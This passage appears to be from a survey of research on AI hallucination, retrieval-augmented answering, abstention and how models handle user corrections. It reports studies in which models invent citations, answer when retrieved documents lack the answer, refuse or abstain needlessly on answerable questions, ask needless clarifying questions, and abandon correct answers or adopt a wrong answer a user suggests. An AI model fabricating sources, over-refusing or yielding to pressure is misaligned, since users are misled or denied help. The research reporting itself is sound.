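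A model asked to name its sources may invent them. Fan and colleagues told every model they tested to cite a source for each factual claim. When Claude Opus 4.5 answered research questions without web search, 38.6% of its claims cited a reference that did not exist or had the wrong details. For GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on, the figure was 28.1%. Because every model was told to cite sources, we can't tell whether the instruction made the answers more or less accurate. But the results do show that a source named from memory is weak evidence for a claim until someone looks it up.

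### Why the added text must contain the missing fact

Kim and colleagues also tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using short factual questions and the same two small models. They looked separately at confident errors that no rewording had corrected, which are the errors most likely to come from missing knowledge. For seven of the methods, they compared results by the stage at which the method acts:

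| Type of method | What it does | Share of detected persistent errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| During generation | Uses the model's internal signals as it writes | Near zero |
| After generation | Examines the finished answer | Near zero |
| External knowledge | Brings in information from outside the model | About 20% |

The 20% covers only the persistent errors that a method had detected. A method that detected half of all persistent errors would correct about 10% of the total.

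The external-knowledge group contains only three widely differing methods, so the figure also doesn't measure retrieval alone. One method gives a small model evidence and a graph of related facts prepared by a larger model. Another comes from research on knowledge editing, which changes facts stored in the model. The third comes from research on answers that miss part of the user's request.

Measuring uncertainty can show that an answer is unreliable, but it doesn't supply a better one. Seven uncertainty-based methods corrected an average of 3.9% of the persistent errors they detected, compared with 29.5% of the errors that rewording could correct.

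The external-knowledge methods also corrected persistent errors less often than errors that rewording could correct. Kim and colleagues suggest that what matters is whether a method actually provides the missing fact. A simple formula shows why. Let *c* be the probability that the added text contains the fact, *u* the probability that the model answers correctly when it does, and *b* the probability that it answers correctly when it doesn't:

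accuracy = *c* × *u* + (1 − *c*) × *b*

Suppose a model rarely knows the answer on its own (*b* = 0.05) but usually answers correctly when the search finds the fact (*u* = 0.9). If the search finds the fact 20% of the time, accuracy is 22%. If it finds the fact 80% of the time, accuracy is 73%. Raising *u* from 0.9 to 1 would add only 2 percentage points in the first case and 8 in the second, so a designer would gain more by improving the search.

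For a persistent error, *b* is close to zero and accuracy is roughly *c* × *u*. A correction rate of 20% could mean that the added text contained the fact a quarter of the time and the model used it in 80% of those cases, or that the text almost always contained the fact and the model usually didn't use it. The two cases need different fixes, so anyone testing a retrieval system should record whether the text contained the fact as well as whether the answer was right.

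By the same formula, if a model already answers a type of question correctly 95% of the time from memory, retrieval with the same search and reading skills would slightly lower its accuracy. Kim and colleagues found that the external-knowledge methods detected all types of error at similar rates, so these methods brought in outside information whether or not the model lacked the fact.

### HalluHard: the same models with and without web search

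Fan and colleagues published HalluHard in February 2026 to test newer models on harder questions. It has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, academic research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Half of the research questions are based on little-known papers with 5 to 30 citations, and half on papers with more than 1,000. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers.

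For the first three subjects, a program checks the answers in four steps:

1. A language model extracts individual claims from the answer, each with the reference it cites.
2. The program searches the web for evidence, up to five times per claim, and stops when a model judges that it has enough.
3. It fetches the full text of selected web pages and PDFs and keeps the most relevant parts, up to about 1,500 words.
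4. A model judges whether the reference is real and correctly described, and whether it supports the claim. If the answer to either question is no, the claim counts as a hallucination.

The hallucination rate is the number of hallucinated claims divided by the number checked. The program doesn't check statements without a citation, so the rate can miss unsupported ones. Coding answers rarely cite sources, so the program instead flags a whole answer if its code installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist.

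To limit the expense, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of the first three subjects and sampled up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per subject. They used all 200 coding questions. They tested two of the models both with and without web search:

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5, without → with search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, without → with search |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% → 33.0% | 33.5% → 35.6% |
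| Research questions | 84.0% → 29.6% | 75.3% → 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% → 29.2% | 74.0% → 48.8% |
| Coding | 25.7% → 29.0% | 32.2% → 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% → 30.2% | 53.8% → 38.2% |

Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average rate of any configuration, at 30%, compared with 60% without search. The average understates the effect on cited claims because it includes coding, where each whole answer is scored as one unit. Across the other three subjects, search cut Opus's average from 71% to 31% and GPT-5.2's from 61% to 46%.

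The benefit varied greatly by subject. Search helped most with research and medicine, where both models had the highest rates without it. It made no clear difference to GPT-5.2's legal answers or Opus's coding answers, whose rates rose by only 2 or 3 points. For legal questions, more reasoning helped GPT-5.2 more than search did, lowering its rate without search from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% at the highest setting. Opus's rate barely changed with reasoning effort.

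The checker was also imperfect. On more than 120 claims from ten research answers, it agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time about whether a reference was real and correctly described, but only 87.9% about whether the reference supported the claim. The two annotators disagreed with each other about support for 7.5% of claims. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but errors of this size are very unlikely to explain a drop from 84% to 30%.

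#### Invented references and real ones that don't support the claim

A model can invent a paper or cite a real one for something that isn't in it. Fan and colleagues give an example of the second error, a claim that the test set SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper cited for this exists, but it describes a requirement that the answers not change over time.

Fan and colleagues reported failures of each type for the research questions. Subtracting the reference failures from the total gives the share of claims that cited a real work that did not support them:

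| Research questions | Reference invented or misdescribed | Real reference, claim unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the false references for both models. The share of claims whose reference was real but didn't support them fell by half for Opus but hardly changed for GPT-5.2, so nearly all of GPT-5.2's improvement came from having fewer false references.

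One likely reason is that finding a paper is easier than reading it. A paper's title appears in many places on the web, but its details are often only in the full text. Much of that text was in PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. Opus cited more encyclopedia-style pages, and GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Fan and colleagues think this difference probably explains much of the gap between the two models. Opus may have done better partly because it chose sources it could read.

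The remaining errors are harder for users to catch. They can often expose an invented paper by searching for its title, but they have to read the relevant part of a real paper to find out whether it supports a claim. The two annotators needed about ten hours to extract and check the claims in ten answers.

False references can also persist. In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose in later answers, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later. A model's input includes its earlier answers, so the model can treat an invented source as if someone had supplied it.

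#### Easy, obscure and invented facts

Models with web search answer nearly all the questions in some older tests correctly. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA's short factual questions correctly, and that about 3% of the reference answers are probably wrong. Each of those questions has a single short answer that a search can often find directly. HalluHard's questions call for long explanations with many details, each of which needs support.

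In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about obscure or made-up facts, artworks and papers. Models were more likely to abstain when an artwork or paper was made up than when it was real but little known. Fan and colleagues suggest that a little-known work leaves enough of a trace in the training data to encourage a guess, but not enough for the model to get the details right. If so, a system that searches only when the model would otherwise abstain will fail to search on many of the questions where the model most needs retrieved text.

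### Legal research tools

Fan and colleagues took 200 of their legal questions from *Hallucination-free?*, a study of commercial legal research tools that Magesh, Surani and colleagues released in 2024 and published in a law journal in 2025. The tools answered from retrieved legal documents, but the study still found hallucination rates of up to 33%.

In HalluHard, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had a hallucination rate of 33.0% on legal questions. The match with the earlier study's figure is a coincidence, because HalluHard counts individual claims and the earlier study counted whole answers. HalluHard does show that newer models still made many unsupported claims on similar questions, even with retrieval. It tested general-purpose models with ordinary web search, so we can't tell from it whether specialist legal tools have improved since 2024.

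Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that a public tracker had found 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from about 200 a year earlier. In one, the court ordered sanctions of more than $110,000 against lawyers who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight made-up quotations. These counts don't give an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings used AI without such mistakes. The rise may reflect wider use and closer scrutiny as well as the tools' performance. Searching a legal database for each cited case would have shown that the 15 did not exist. It is harder to spot a real case cited for something the court never held, so a count of fabricated citations probably misses many errors of that kind.

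### What newer figures show

HalluHard's two comparisons use models that companies have since replaced. Later results suggest progress, but the ones below don't compare the same model on the same questions with and without search.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported a factual error. Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the reported error. OpenAI chose these conversations because earlier models had failed on them, so error rates would be much higher than in ordinary use. The choice may also favour a newer model because it didn't make the original mistakes.

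Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports results on factual questions that the model had to answer from memory. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. Retrieval would be most useful on the questions where the model now guesses.

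Voss also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, then unreleased, had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on a November update of AA-Omniscience. AA-Omniscience is a test of factual questions by the company Artificial Analysis. This was the lowest rate among models that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, a condition that excludes models that keep their rate low mainly by abstaining. The result isn't comparable with HalluHard's 30%, because HalluHard measures cited claims in long answers.

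An older benchmark, FACTS, scores models separately on answering with search and answering from memory. According to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 83.8% with search and 76.4% from memory, and GPT-5 scored 77.7% and 55.8%. The differences of 7 and 22 points don't measure the effect of search, because the two parts use different questions. The search questions cover topics missing from the training data or requiring specific details, so without search the models would probably have scored lower on them than on the memory questions.

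In *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries aren't ...*, Petrova (2026) reports an analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the widely used summaries that appear above search results and always draw on web pages. About one in nine of their claims had no support in the pages they cited. Some of those claims may still be true, but a reader who follows the link won't find the evidence there. If a summary made nine claims, each with an independent one-in-nine chance of lacking support, the chance of at least one unsupported claim would be about 65%.

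## What to do when retrieved context is incomplete or wrong

To give the traveller her deadline, the assistant needs two passages, the hotel's saver-rate terms and the record of her booking. A search could go wrong in three ways:

- **Missing:** it returns only the train terms, so the passages lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** it returns an old copy of the saver terms, which gives the deadline as 7 days before arrival instead of 14.
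- **Ambiguous:** she has a second hotel booking at another rate, and the search returns the terms for both.

If the retrieved context doesn't contain the answer, the assistant should search again. If a passage may be wrong, it should look for another source. If a user asks about her booking and the records show two, it should ask which one she means. A model that checks only whether it has enough text to write an answer can detect a missing answer, but not a wrong passage or an ambiguous request.

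### Where the errors start

In *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a typical retrieval system and sorted its errors into 16 types, grouped by the stage that caused them. The system gave 832 wrong answers to 3,108 English questions about documents in fields such as finance, law and medicine. The researchers then split the documents at sentence boundaries instead of a fixed length, and passed more passages to the model.

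| Stage | Example of an error | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting documents into passages | A passage says "the country", so a search about the Philippines misses it | 239 | 88 |
| Finding passages | The question is about two companies, but every passage found is about one of them | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking the passages and keeping the best | The system finds a defendant's sentence but ranks it too low to reach the model | 59 | 28 |
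| Writing the answer | The model mixes up facts about two defendants | 272 | 288 |

Total errors fell by 36%, to 534, with the same model writing the answers. Two-thirds of the original errors arose before that model received any input. Most of the errors it introduced were misreadings of a passage (178 cases), and fewer were invented content (34).

The division into stages is rough, because a language model did the sorting and its stage labels matched those of human experts only 58% of the time. The total is more reliable, because people checked 406 of the answers marked wrong and confirmed that 377 were.

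### When the passages lack the answer

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if the passages contain enough information to support a plausible, definitive answer. If someone asks which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

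Joren and colleagues had a language model apply this definition automatically:

1. The model receives the question, the passages and one worked example.
2. It lists the smaller questions it would have to settle, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic.
3. It answers each of them.
4. It labels the context sufficient or insufficient.

A live system can use the rater because it doesn't need the correct answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro, used as the rater, matched human labels in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. Checking whether the passages contained the reference answer, which a live system can't do, matched human labels in 81%.

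Joren and colleagues also had several models answer the questions in these 115 cases. People had labelled the context sufficient in 63 cases and insufficient in 52.

| Model | Sufficient context: correct / abstained / wrong | Insufficient context: correct / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% / 2% / 14% | 10% / 50% / 40% |
| GPT-4o | 83% / 5% / 13% | 23% / 62% / 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% / 11% / 3% | 10% / 54% / 37% |
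| Gemma 2 27B | 71% / 3% / 25% | 10% / 56% / 35% |

The figures come from 2024 models and are now out of date, but they show that a model can abstain too rarely when the retrieved context lacks the answer and still make mistakes when the context contains it.

A general assistant that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose many useful answers. On three larger question sets, the models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they remembered the answer or supplied a missing step from memory, and sometimes they guessed right on a yes/no question. A system that must answer only from its documents should still reject those answers.

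Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate of how likely it was to be right. They used logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several signals into one probability:

*P*(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *a* − *b* × confidence − *c* × sufficient

"Sufficient" is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if it isn't, and the weights *a*, *b* and *c* are estimated from past answers. With invented weights of 1, 3 and 1, a model that is 80% confident has an 8% chance of error if the context is sufficient and 20% if it isn't. At 40% confidence with insufficient context, the chance is 45%. A designer who limits the chance of error to 30% would let the model answer in the first two cases and make it abstain in the third.

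Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of given answers that were correct. The largest gains ranged from 2% to 10%, depending on the model and question set, but Gemma gained nothing on the set where it did worst. Training a small model to abstain worked badly. Joren and colleagues took questions with insufficient context and replaced their answers with "I don't know" in a fifth of the training data. On one question set, the trained model abstained on 2% of questions, down from 12% before training, and its wrong answers rose from 59% to 75%.

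#### Newer models

Evidence on newer models is patchy. *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) examines the same failure but still tests only Gemini 1.5 Pro. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) tested newer open-weight models with questions about people and things that did not appear in the documents supplied. Most models invented more answers as the documents got longer. The rate rose from 10% to 79% for GLM-4.6, but fell from 41% to 15% for Qwen3-Next-80B. DeepSeek-V3 read documents accurately 88% of the time at one length but made up answers to 30% of the questions about things that weren't there, so a good reading score doesn't show that a model will avoid inventing answers when the documents don't contain them.

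Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, tested three commercial retrieval products on 1,000 short factual questions. They gave each product the same 1,000 documents, one collected for each question. For 18 questions, the document turned out not to contain the answer, so a product that answers only from its documents should decline. They asked every question three times, so each product had 54 trials in which the document lacked the answer.

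| Product and model | Correct answers, all questions | Abstentions, all questions | Answers given when the documents lacked them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3 Flash | 96.8% | 0.2% | 53 of 54 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | 94.8% | 3.3% | 12 of 54 |
| CustomGPT.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.6% | 11.1% | 9 of 54 |

Google's product scored highest on accuracy partly because it almost never declined to answer. Of its 53 unsupported answers, 33 were correct, presumably because the model drew on its training data. The study did not test private documents, where answering without support would probably cause more errors.

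All three authors work for CustomGPT.ai, which makes one of the products. They disclose this and have released their logs, and their product came last on accuracy. It gave fewer unsupported answers than OpenAI's product, but with only 18 questions that difference could easily be chance. The gap between those two products and Google's is too large to be explained so easily by chance. The study compared the products as configured, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting, so it doesn't rank the underlying models.

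### When the model abstains although it has the answer

A system can also be too cautious, abstaining even though the retrieved text contains the answer. Do Rosario and colleagues examined failures of the CustomGPT.ai product in pilot runs and give two accounts of the result. In one, such abstentions make up a third of the failures. In the other, that third also includes wrong answers, which would make over-caution less common. They don't report how many failures they examined.

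In the main test, the documents contained the answers to 982 of the 1,000 questions, yet the product declined to answer those questions 289 times over the three runs, or about 10% of the time. It cited nothing in 258 of these cases, which the authors take to mean that its search had found nothing. If so, declining was reasonable given what the model had, and the remedy is a better search. The other 31 abstentions came with sources. But a reply that declines to answer may cite nothing even when the search did find something, so the number of over-cautious abstentions could be higher than 31.

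Stronger evidence comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Amazon, who had no stake in that product. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that models could answer from a passage and introduced flaws. Mild flaws left the question answerable, while more serious ones meant that the model should refuse and give the reason. GPT-4o missed only 4% of the necessary refusals, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. The mild flaws were meant to tempt models into refusing, so the rate of needless refusals is probably lower on ordinary questions. Models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to make more needless ones (correlation −0.78).

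The best model on single passages, Claude Sonnet 4, refused for the right reason 73% of the time. With several documents, its score fell to 36%, and the best score by any model was 47%. These figures understate how often models refused, because a refusal for the wrong reason counted as a failure. Models often said that information was missing when the problem was ambiguity. In a retrieval system, that mistake would trigger another search when the system should ask the user a question. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason at greater length improved its score by less than one percentage point.

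### When a passage supports a wrong answer

Context can be sufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition even if it is false. The old copy of the saver terms would count as sufficient because it contains a clear deadline.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured the difference between missing and misleading evidence with a benchmark called GRAB-RAG. It poses the same questions with four kinds of context, each filling five slots:

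- **Supportive:** passages that contain the answer fill all five slots.
- **Degraded:** they fill three slots, and related passages without the answer fill the other two.
- **Missing:** all five passages are related but lack the answer.
- **Misleading:** one passage supports a wrong answer, and the other four lack any answer.

A program made each misleading passage by replacing the correct answer with something of the same type. For a question about who sang a song, it changed "Tami Lynn" to "Anne Archer" and left the rest of the passage alone. The benchmark has 1,000 questions, half from real searches and half requiring several steps. The program could make a suitable replacement for 532 of them.

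The test used three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters: Phi-4-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Told to abstain if the passages lacked the answer, they answered at most 3% of the questions with missing evidence, but 41.6% of those with a misleading passage. Of the answers given with a misleading passage, 63% repeated the planted error and only 3% were correct. The share of these questions answered ranged from 14% for Phi on the multi-step questions to 74% for Llama on the search questions. Setiawan suggests that the false detail in a multi-step question often clashes with another step, which makes it easier to notice.

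Setiawan compared five policies, three of which changed only the instructions. The other two ran the model a second time without any passages and used its answer from memory as a check:

- **Conflict check:** if the answer from memory differs from the answer based on the passages, the system abstains.
- **Contradiction check:** a separate small model compares each passage with the answer from memory. If any passage contradicts it, the system abstains.

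In both checks, the system keeps the answer based on the passages if the model can't answer from memory or is less than 50% confident in its answer from memory. The last column below counts questions the model answered correctly from supportive passages under the simple instruction to abstain, but declined to answer under the other policy.

| Policy | Answered with a misleading passage | Answered with supportive passages | Correct answers lost with supportive passages |
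|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of abstaining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to abstain | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% by definition |
| Instruction to reason first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Conflict check | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
| Contradiction check | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

With supportive passages, the simple instruction also turned 378 answers into abstentions, and 173 of those answers had been correct. The last column does not show these lost correct answers.

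Both checks greatly reduced answers based on misleading passages, but the conflict check discarded half of the correct answers and the contradiction check almost a third. When the context was degraded, each discarded more than half. Suppose one request in ten returns a misleading passage, and the model would answer 60% of the other requests correctly from supportive passages. Over 1,000 requests, the conflict check would prevent about 28 answers based on misleading passages and withhold about 269 correct ones. It would also stop some other wrong answers, but few users would accept losing so many correct ones. Setiawan presents both checks as diagnostic tools and does not recommend deploying them.

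The checks fail because they rely on the model's memory, which is least reliable on the questions where retrieval is most useful. Without passages, the models answered only 12% of the 532 questions correctly. In one test with Llama, Setiawan replaced the answer from memory with the true answer. The contradiction check then discarded 1.1% of correct answers instead of 30.5%, and it still caught nearly all the misleading passages. A real system doesn't have the true answer, but it could compare the passage with an independent source, which Setiawan leaves for future work. The source would have to be independent because two web pages that copied the same outdated terms would match.

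Setiawan did not test larger models, so their abstention rates with this kind of misleading passage are unknown. Setiawan cites a 2024 paper by Xie and colleagues, which found that large models of that time readily accepted false evidence if it was coherent, even when it conflicted with what they had learned. Greater size or knowledge may therefore not be enough to protect a model from misleading passages. A newer model that remembers more facts might notice a false claim about a well-known singer, but it could not tell from memory that a hotel policy was outdated.

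### When the passages answer several readings

Retrieved context can also pass the sufficiency test when the question is ambiguous. Joren and colleagues give the example "What sport does Mia play?", where one passage describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and another describes a Mia from California who plays volleyball. They count this context as sufficient because it answers the question for either Mia, but the assistant still has to find out which one the user means.

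Some ambiguities appear only after a search. A user might ask whether "the language that descended from Common Brittonic" is still spoken, unaware that Welsh, Breton and Cornish all descended from it. He, Popa and Danilevsky (2026), in *A Small Model Asks Better*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters to detect such cases. It runs once before the search, using only the conversation, and again afterwards, adding the retrieved documents. Each time it either lets the request through or writes a clarifying question. If the request has two or three possible meanings, the model gives a short answer for each before asking which one the user means. If there are four to eight, it only lists them, and if there are more, it asks an open question.

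The training data include 742 requests that look ambiguous but aren't. For example, "What are their capabilities?" is clear if the previous message was about bots. The table shows how often each model made the right decision on 383 test requests:

| Model | Ambiguous: asked | Clear: didn't ask | Looks ambiguous but is clear: didn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.1 3B, trained | 91.3% | 99.5% | 96.2% |
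| Granite 4.1 3B, untrained | 26.9% | 88.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o | 48.1% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |

GPT-5.6 Sol detected ambiguity slightly more often than the small trained model, but it also responded with needless questions to more than a quarter of the ordinary clear requests. In a similar small model, removing the deceptive examples from training reduced accuracy on such requests from 87% to 35%.

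The trained model also wrote more complete questions, naming 91% of the relevant options when it had documents and correctly identified an ambiguity, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *RAC* (2026) likewise trains a model to base its clarifying questions on retrieved passages, which should make the model less likely to offer options that don't exist.

The trained model made no mistakes on the 196 test requests that came with documents, but that part of the test was easier. It contained no requests that only looked ambiguous, and most real searches return several related passages. The labels for the deceptive requests are also less certain. Two annotators disagreed on 4 of the 20 they both checked, though those disagreements are too few to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's low score.

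He and colleagues measured when the model asked and what it asked, but not whether the final answers improved. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *InteractComp*, did measure answers, using other models. They wrote 210 questions that fit both an obscure target and a better-known alternative. A simulated user knew the distinguishing details but could reply only "yes", "no" or "I don't know". GPT-5 scored as follows:

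| What GPT-5 could use | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Memory only | 7.6% |
| Search | 9.5% |
| Questions to the user | 25.2% |
| Search and questions | 13.7% |
| All the distinguishing details from the start | 67.9% |

Search alone barely helped, because it couldn't reveal which target the user had in mind. GPT-5 did worse with search and questions together than with questions alone, perhaps because it searched instead of asking. That would fit Su and Cardie's finding that retrieved passages make models less likely to ask what the user meant. In another test, requiring at least eight questions raised GPT-5's accuracy from 20% to 40%, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained little.

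Deng and colleagues designed every question so that the model had to ask for more information, so these gains would be smaller for an ordinary assistant. Few users would answer eight questions for a 40% chance of a correct answer. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the test counts correct answers without checking whether each one had support.

### Choosing what to do next

The assistant should search the company's records before it asks the user a question, since a search takes none of the user's effort. The system should keep retrieved facts separate from the model's own conclusions, because an early mistake can misdirect later searches. Mishra and colleagues point out that asking the model to criticize its own work is not a reliable safeguard, because the criticism depends on the same fallible judgment that produced the work.

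The table below combines these findings into a procedure, which none of the studies tested as a whole.

| What the system finds | What to do | In the traveller's case |
|---|---|---|
| The passages support one answer and no source conflicts with it | Answer and cite the passages | Give the deadline, citing the saver terms and her booking |
| The passages lack the answer, but there are other places to look | Search again with a different query | Look up her booking, then the terms for that rate |
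| Two sources disagree | Search for a newer or more authoritative source; if that fails, explain the conflict and abstain | Check which copy of the terms applied when she booked |
| The answer depends on what the user meant, and the records don't show it | Ask, or give each answer if there are only two or three | Ask which hotel booking she means |
| The model is about to abstain, but a sufficiency check finds an answer in the passages | Read the passages again, then answer if they support it | Combine the saver terms with her arrival date |
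| The search limit is reached and the user can't supply the fact | Abstain and say what is missing | Say that the terms weren't in the files and suggest contacting the hotel |

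## How models respond when a user questions or corrects an answer

An assistant that searches carefully and asks good questions will still give some wrong answers, and often the user is the one who objects. The right response depends on what the user objects to.

When the traveller replies, "No, I meant the hotel," the assistant should accept the correction at once, because she knows what she meant. But suppose the assistant correctly gives the hotel deadline as 14 days before arrival, and she replies, "No, it's 7 days." This is a claim about the hotel's terms, which don't depend on what she believes. She may have seen an old copy, or the old terms may have applied when she booked. The assistant should check the terms again and change its answer only if it finds support for hers.

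Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, use two terms from conversation analysis that fit this difference. Epistemic status is whether a person has the right to know something or access to it, and epistemic stance is how certain they sound. The traveller has the status to say which booking she meant, even if she says it hesitantly. If she insists on 7 days, her stance changes but her status stays the same.

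A user can correct both the model's reading of her question and a fact in its answer in one message. If she writes "No, I meant the hotel, and that's 7 days", this settles which booking she means but not the deadline. Her memory can be evidence about a fact, such as which rate she chose, but the booking record is usually better evidence.

### Correcting what the user meant

When a model's answer shows that it misunderstood a question, the user may clarify what they meant, which is called a third-position repair. Early models often failed to use these corrections. *No that's not what I meant* (Balaraman, Eshghi and colleagues, 2023) introduced Repair-QA, a set of 3,305 short conversations based on ambiguous questions from AmbigQA, each with two alternative third-position repairs. In one example, a user asks for the name of the princess in *Frozen*, the system says Elsa, and the user replies,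 "no I mean the name of the younger sister", so the system should now answer Anna. In a sample of 100 corrections, 93% depended on the earlier conversation for part of their meaning, so a model can't treat the last message as a new question.

The researchers gave GPT-3 Davinci each conversation and, separately, a single question that already included the correction. The two answers matched only 11.7% of the time. With ten examples of repairs in the prompt, they matched 31.9% of the time, and replies of "unknown" to the conversations fell from 230 to 57. The test measures only whether the answers are consistent, not whether they are true. It was strict enough to count "Ministry of Information" and "British Ministry of Information" as a mismatch, but most mismatches were plainly different answers.

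Davinci was much better at rewriting the question. With ten examples in the prompt, two of the researchers rated its rewrites 4.56 out of 5 for avoiding the original misunderstanding. Having a model write out the corrected question before answering it may therefore help, though Balaraman and colleagues did not test the two steps together.

Chiyah-Garcia, Suglia and Eshghi (2024), in *Repairs in a Block World*, studied corrections that refer to an image. A person tells a simulated robot which of ten identical-looking blocks to move, the robot points to the wrong one, and the person corrects it. The data set, BlockWorld-Repairs, has 795 of these dialogues. People who read them picked the intended block 68% of the time from the instruction alone and 75% after the correction. Without special training, GPT-4o picked it 41% of the time after the correction. Two smaller models, LLaVA and Idefics2,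 picked it 13% and 0% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

| Training on instructions and corrections | LLaVA, right block after a correction | Idefics2, right block after a correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 0% |
| Scored on the whole conversation | 44% | 26% |
| Scored on everything except the robot's wrong choice | 37% | 32% |
| Scored on the final answer only | 54% | 47% |

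Standard training rewards a model for reproducing the whole conversation, including the robot's wrong choice. Scoring only the final answer worked better for both Idefics2 and LLaVA. Leaving out just the wrong choice helped Idefics2 but not LLaVA, so learning from the mistake can't fully explain why standard training did worse. Neither change clearly helped with the harder task of finding where to put the block. Idefics2 did best on corrections (58%) when trained only on them, but it then found the right block from a first instruction only 21% of the time.

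The models in both studies are long out of date. Balaraman and colleagues attributed the results to how rarely such corrections appear in training data, and in both studies examples of repair greatly improved the models' performance.

### Five models and three follow-up questions

When a user questions a fact, the model also has to decide whether the objection is right. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, tested this with 5,111 short mathematics problems, of which 2,511 had a solution and 2,600 did not. After each model's first answer, the researchers tried three follow-ups in separate copies of the conversation:

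- "Are you sure?"
- The same question with the model's answer in it, such as "Are you sure it's 460?"
- A suggested answer, "Shouldn't it be 36?", which was wrong for every solvable problem.

A first answer to an unsolvable problem counted as right if the model said it couldn't give a solution and wrong if it gave a number. The ranges below cover the three follow-ups.

| Model | Right at first, solvable | Right at first, unsolvable | Correct solvable answers kept | What happened to wrong solvable answers |
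|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97% | 41% | 99% | 72–73% kept |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 45% | 97–100% | 75–82% kept |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 42% | 98% | 57–59% kept, 12–24% corrected |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 95% | 18% | 57–69% | 62–70% corrected |
| Mistral 7B | 85% | 40% | 63–92% | Up to 62% corrected, but 79% became a different wrong answer after "36" |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 mostly kept their answers, right or wrong. On unsolvable problems, where they made far more errors, GPT-4o kept 73% to 77% of its wrong answers and Phi-4 kept 77% to 92%. DeepSeek's distilled model, a Llama model trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1, changed its answers more often. On solvable problems, it corrected most of its wrong answers but abandoned 31% to 43% of its correct ones. It abandoned the most correct answers after the least informative follow-up, "Are you sure?"

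Mistral kept 92% of its correct answers when the follow-up repeated the answer, but only 64% after "Are you sure?" alone. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, because a program counted any reply without an answer in a marked box as wrong. A reply of "Yes, I'm sure" could therefore have counted as abandoning the answer.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was firm on solvable problems, but it answered with the suggested 36 1,127 times on the 2,600 unsolvable ones, where it had no correct number to compare with the suggestion. These replies count as confabulation even though the user supplied the number, because nothing in the problem supported it. GPT-4o was the only model that did not give 36 more often after the suggestion.

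The scoring of unsolvable problems is somewhat harsh. In one problem, each of 16 rows holds −6 crayons. GPT-4o pointed out that the number of crayons can't be negative, assumed 6 was intended, and answered 96, which counted as wrong. According to a classifier with 75% accuracy, between 42% (Phi-4) and 70% (Claude) of wrong answers to unsolvable problems mentioned the flaw, so the user at least had a chance to notice it.

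The study appeared in July 2026, but it tested models from 2024 and 2025, and Lachenmaier and colleagues note that some already have successors. The figures for wrong answers to solvable problems also come from few cases, about 50 for Claude. The results are better read as examples of how models can behave under questioning than as a guide to current products.

### Why neither firmness nor compliance is reliability

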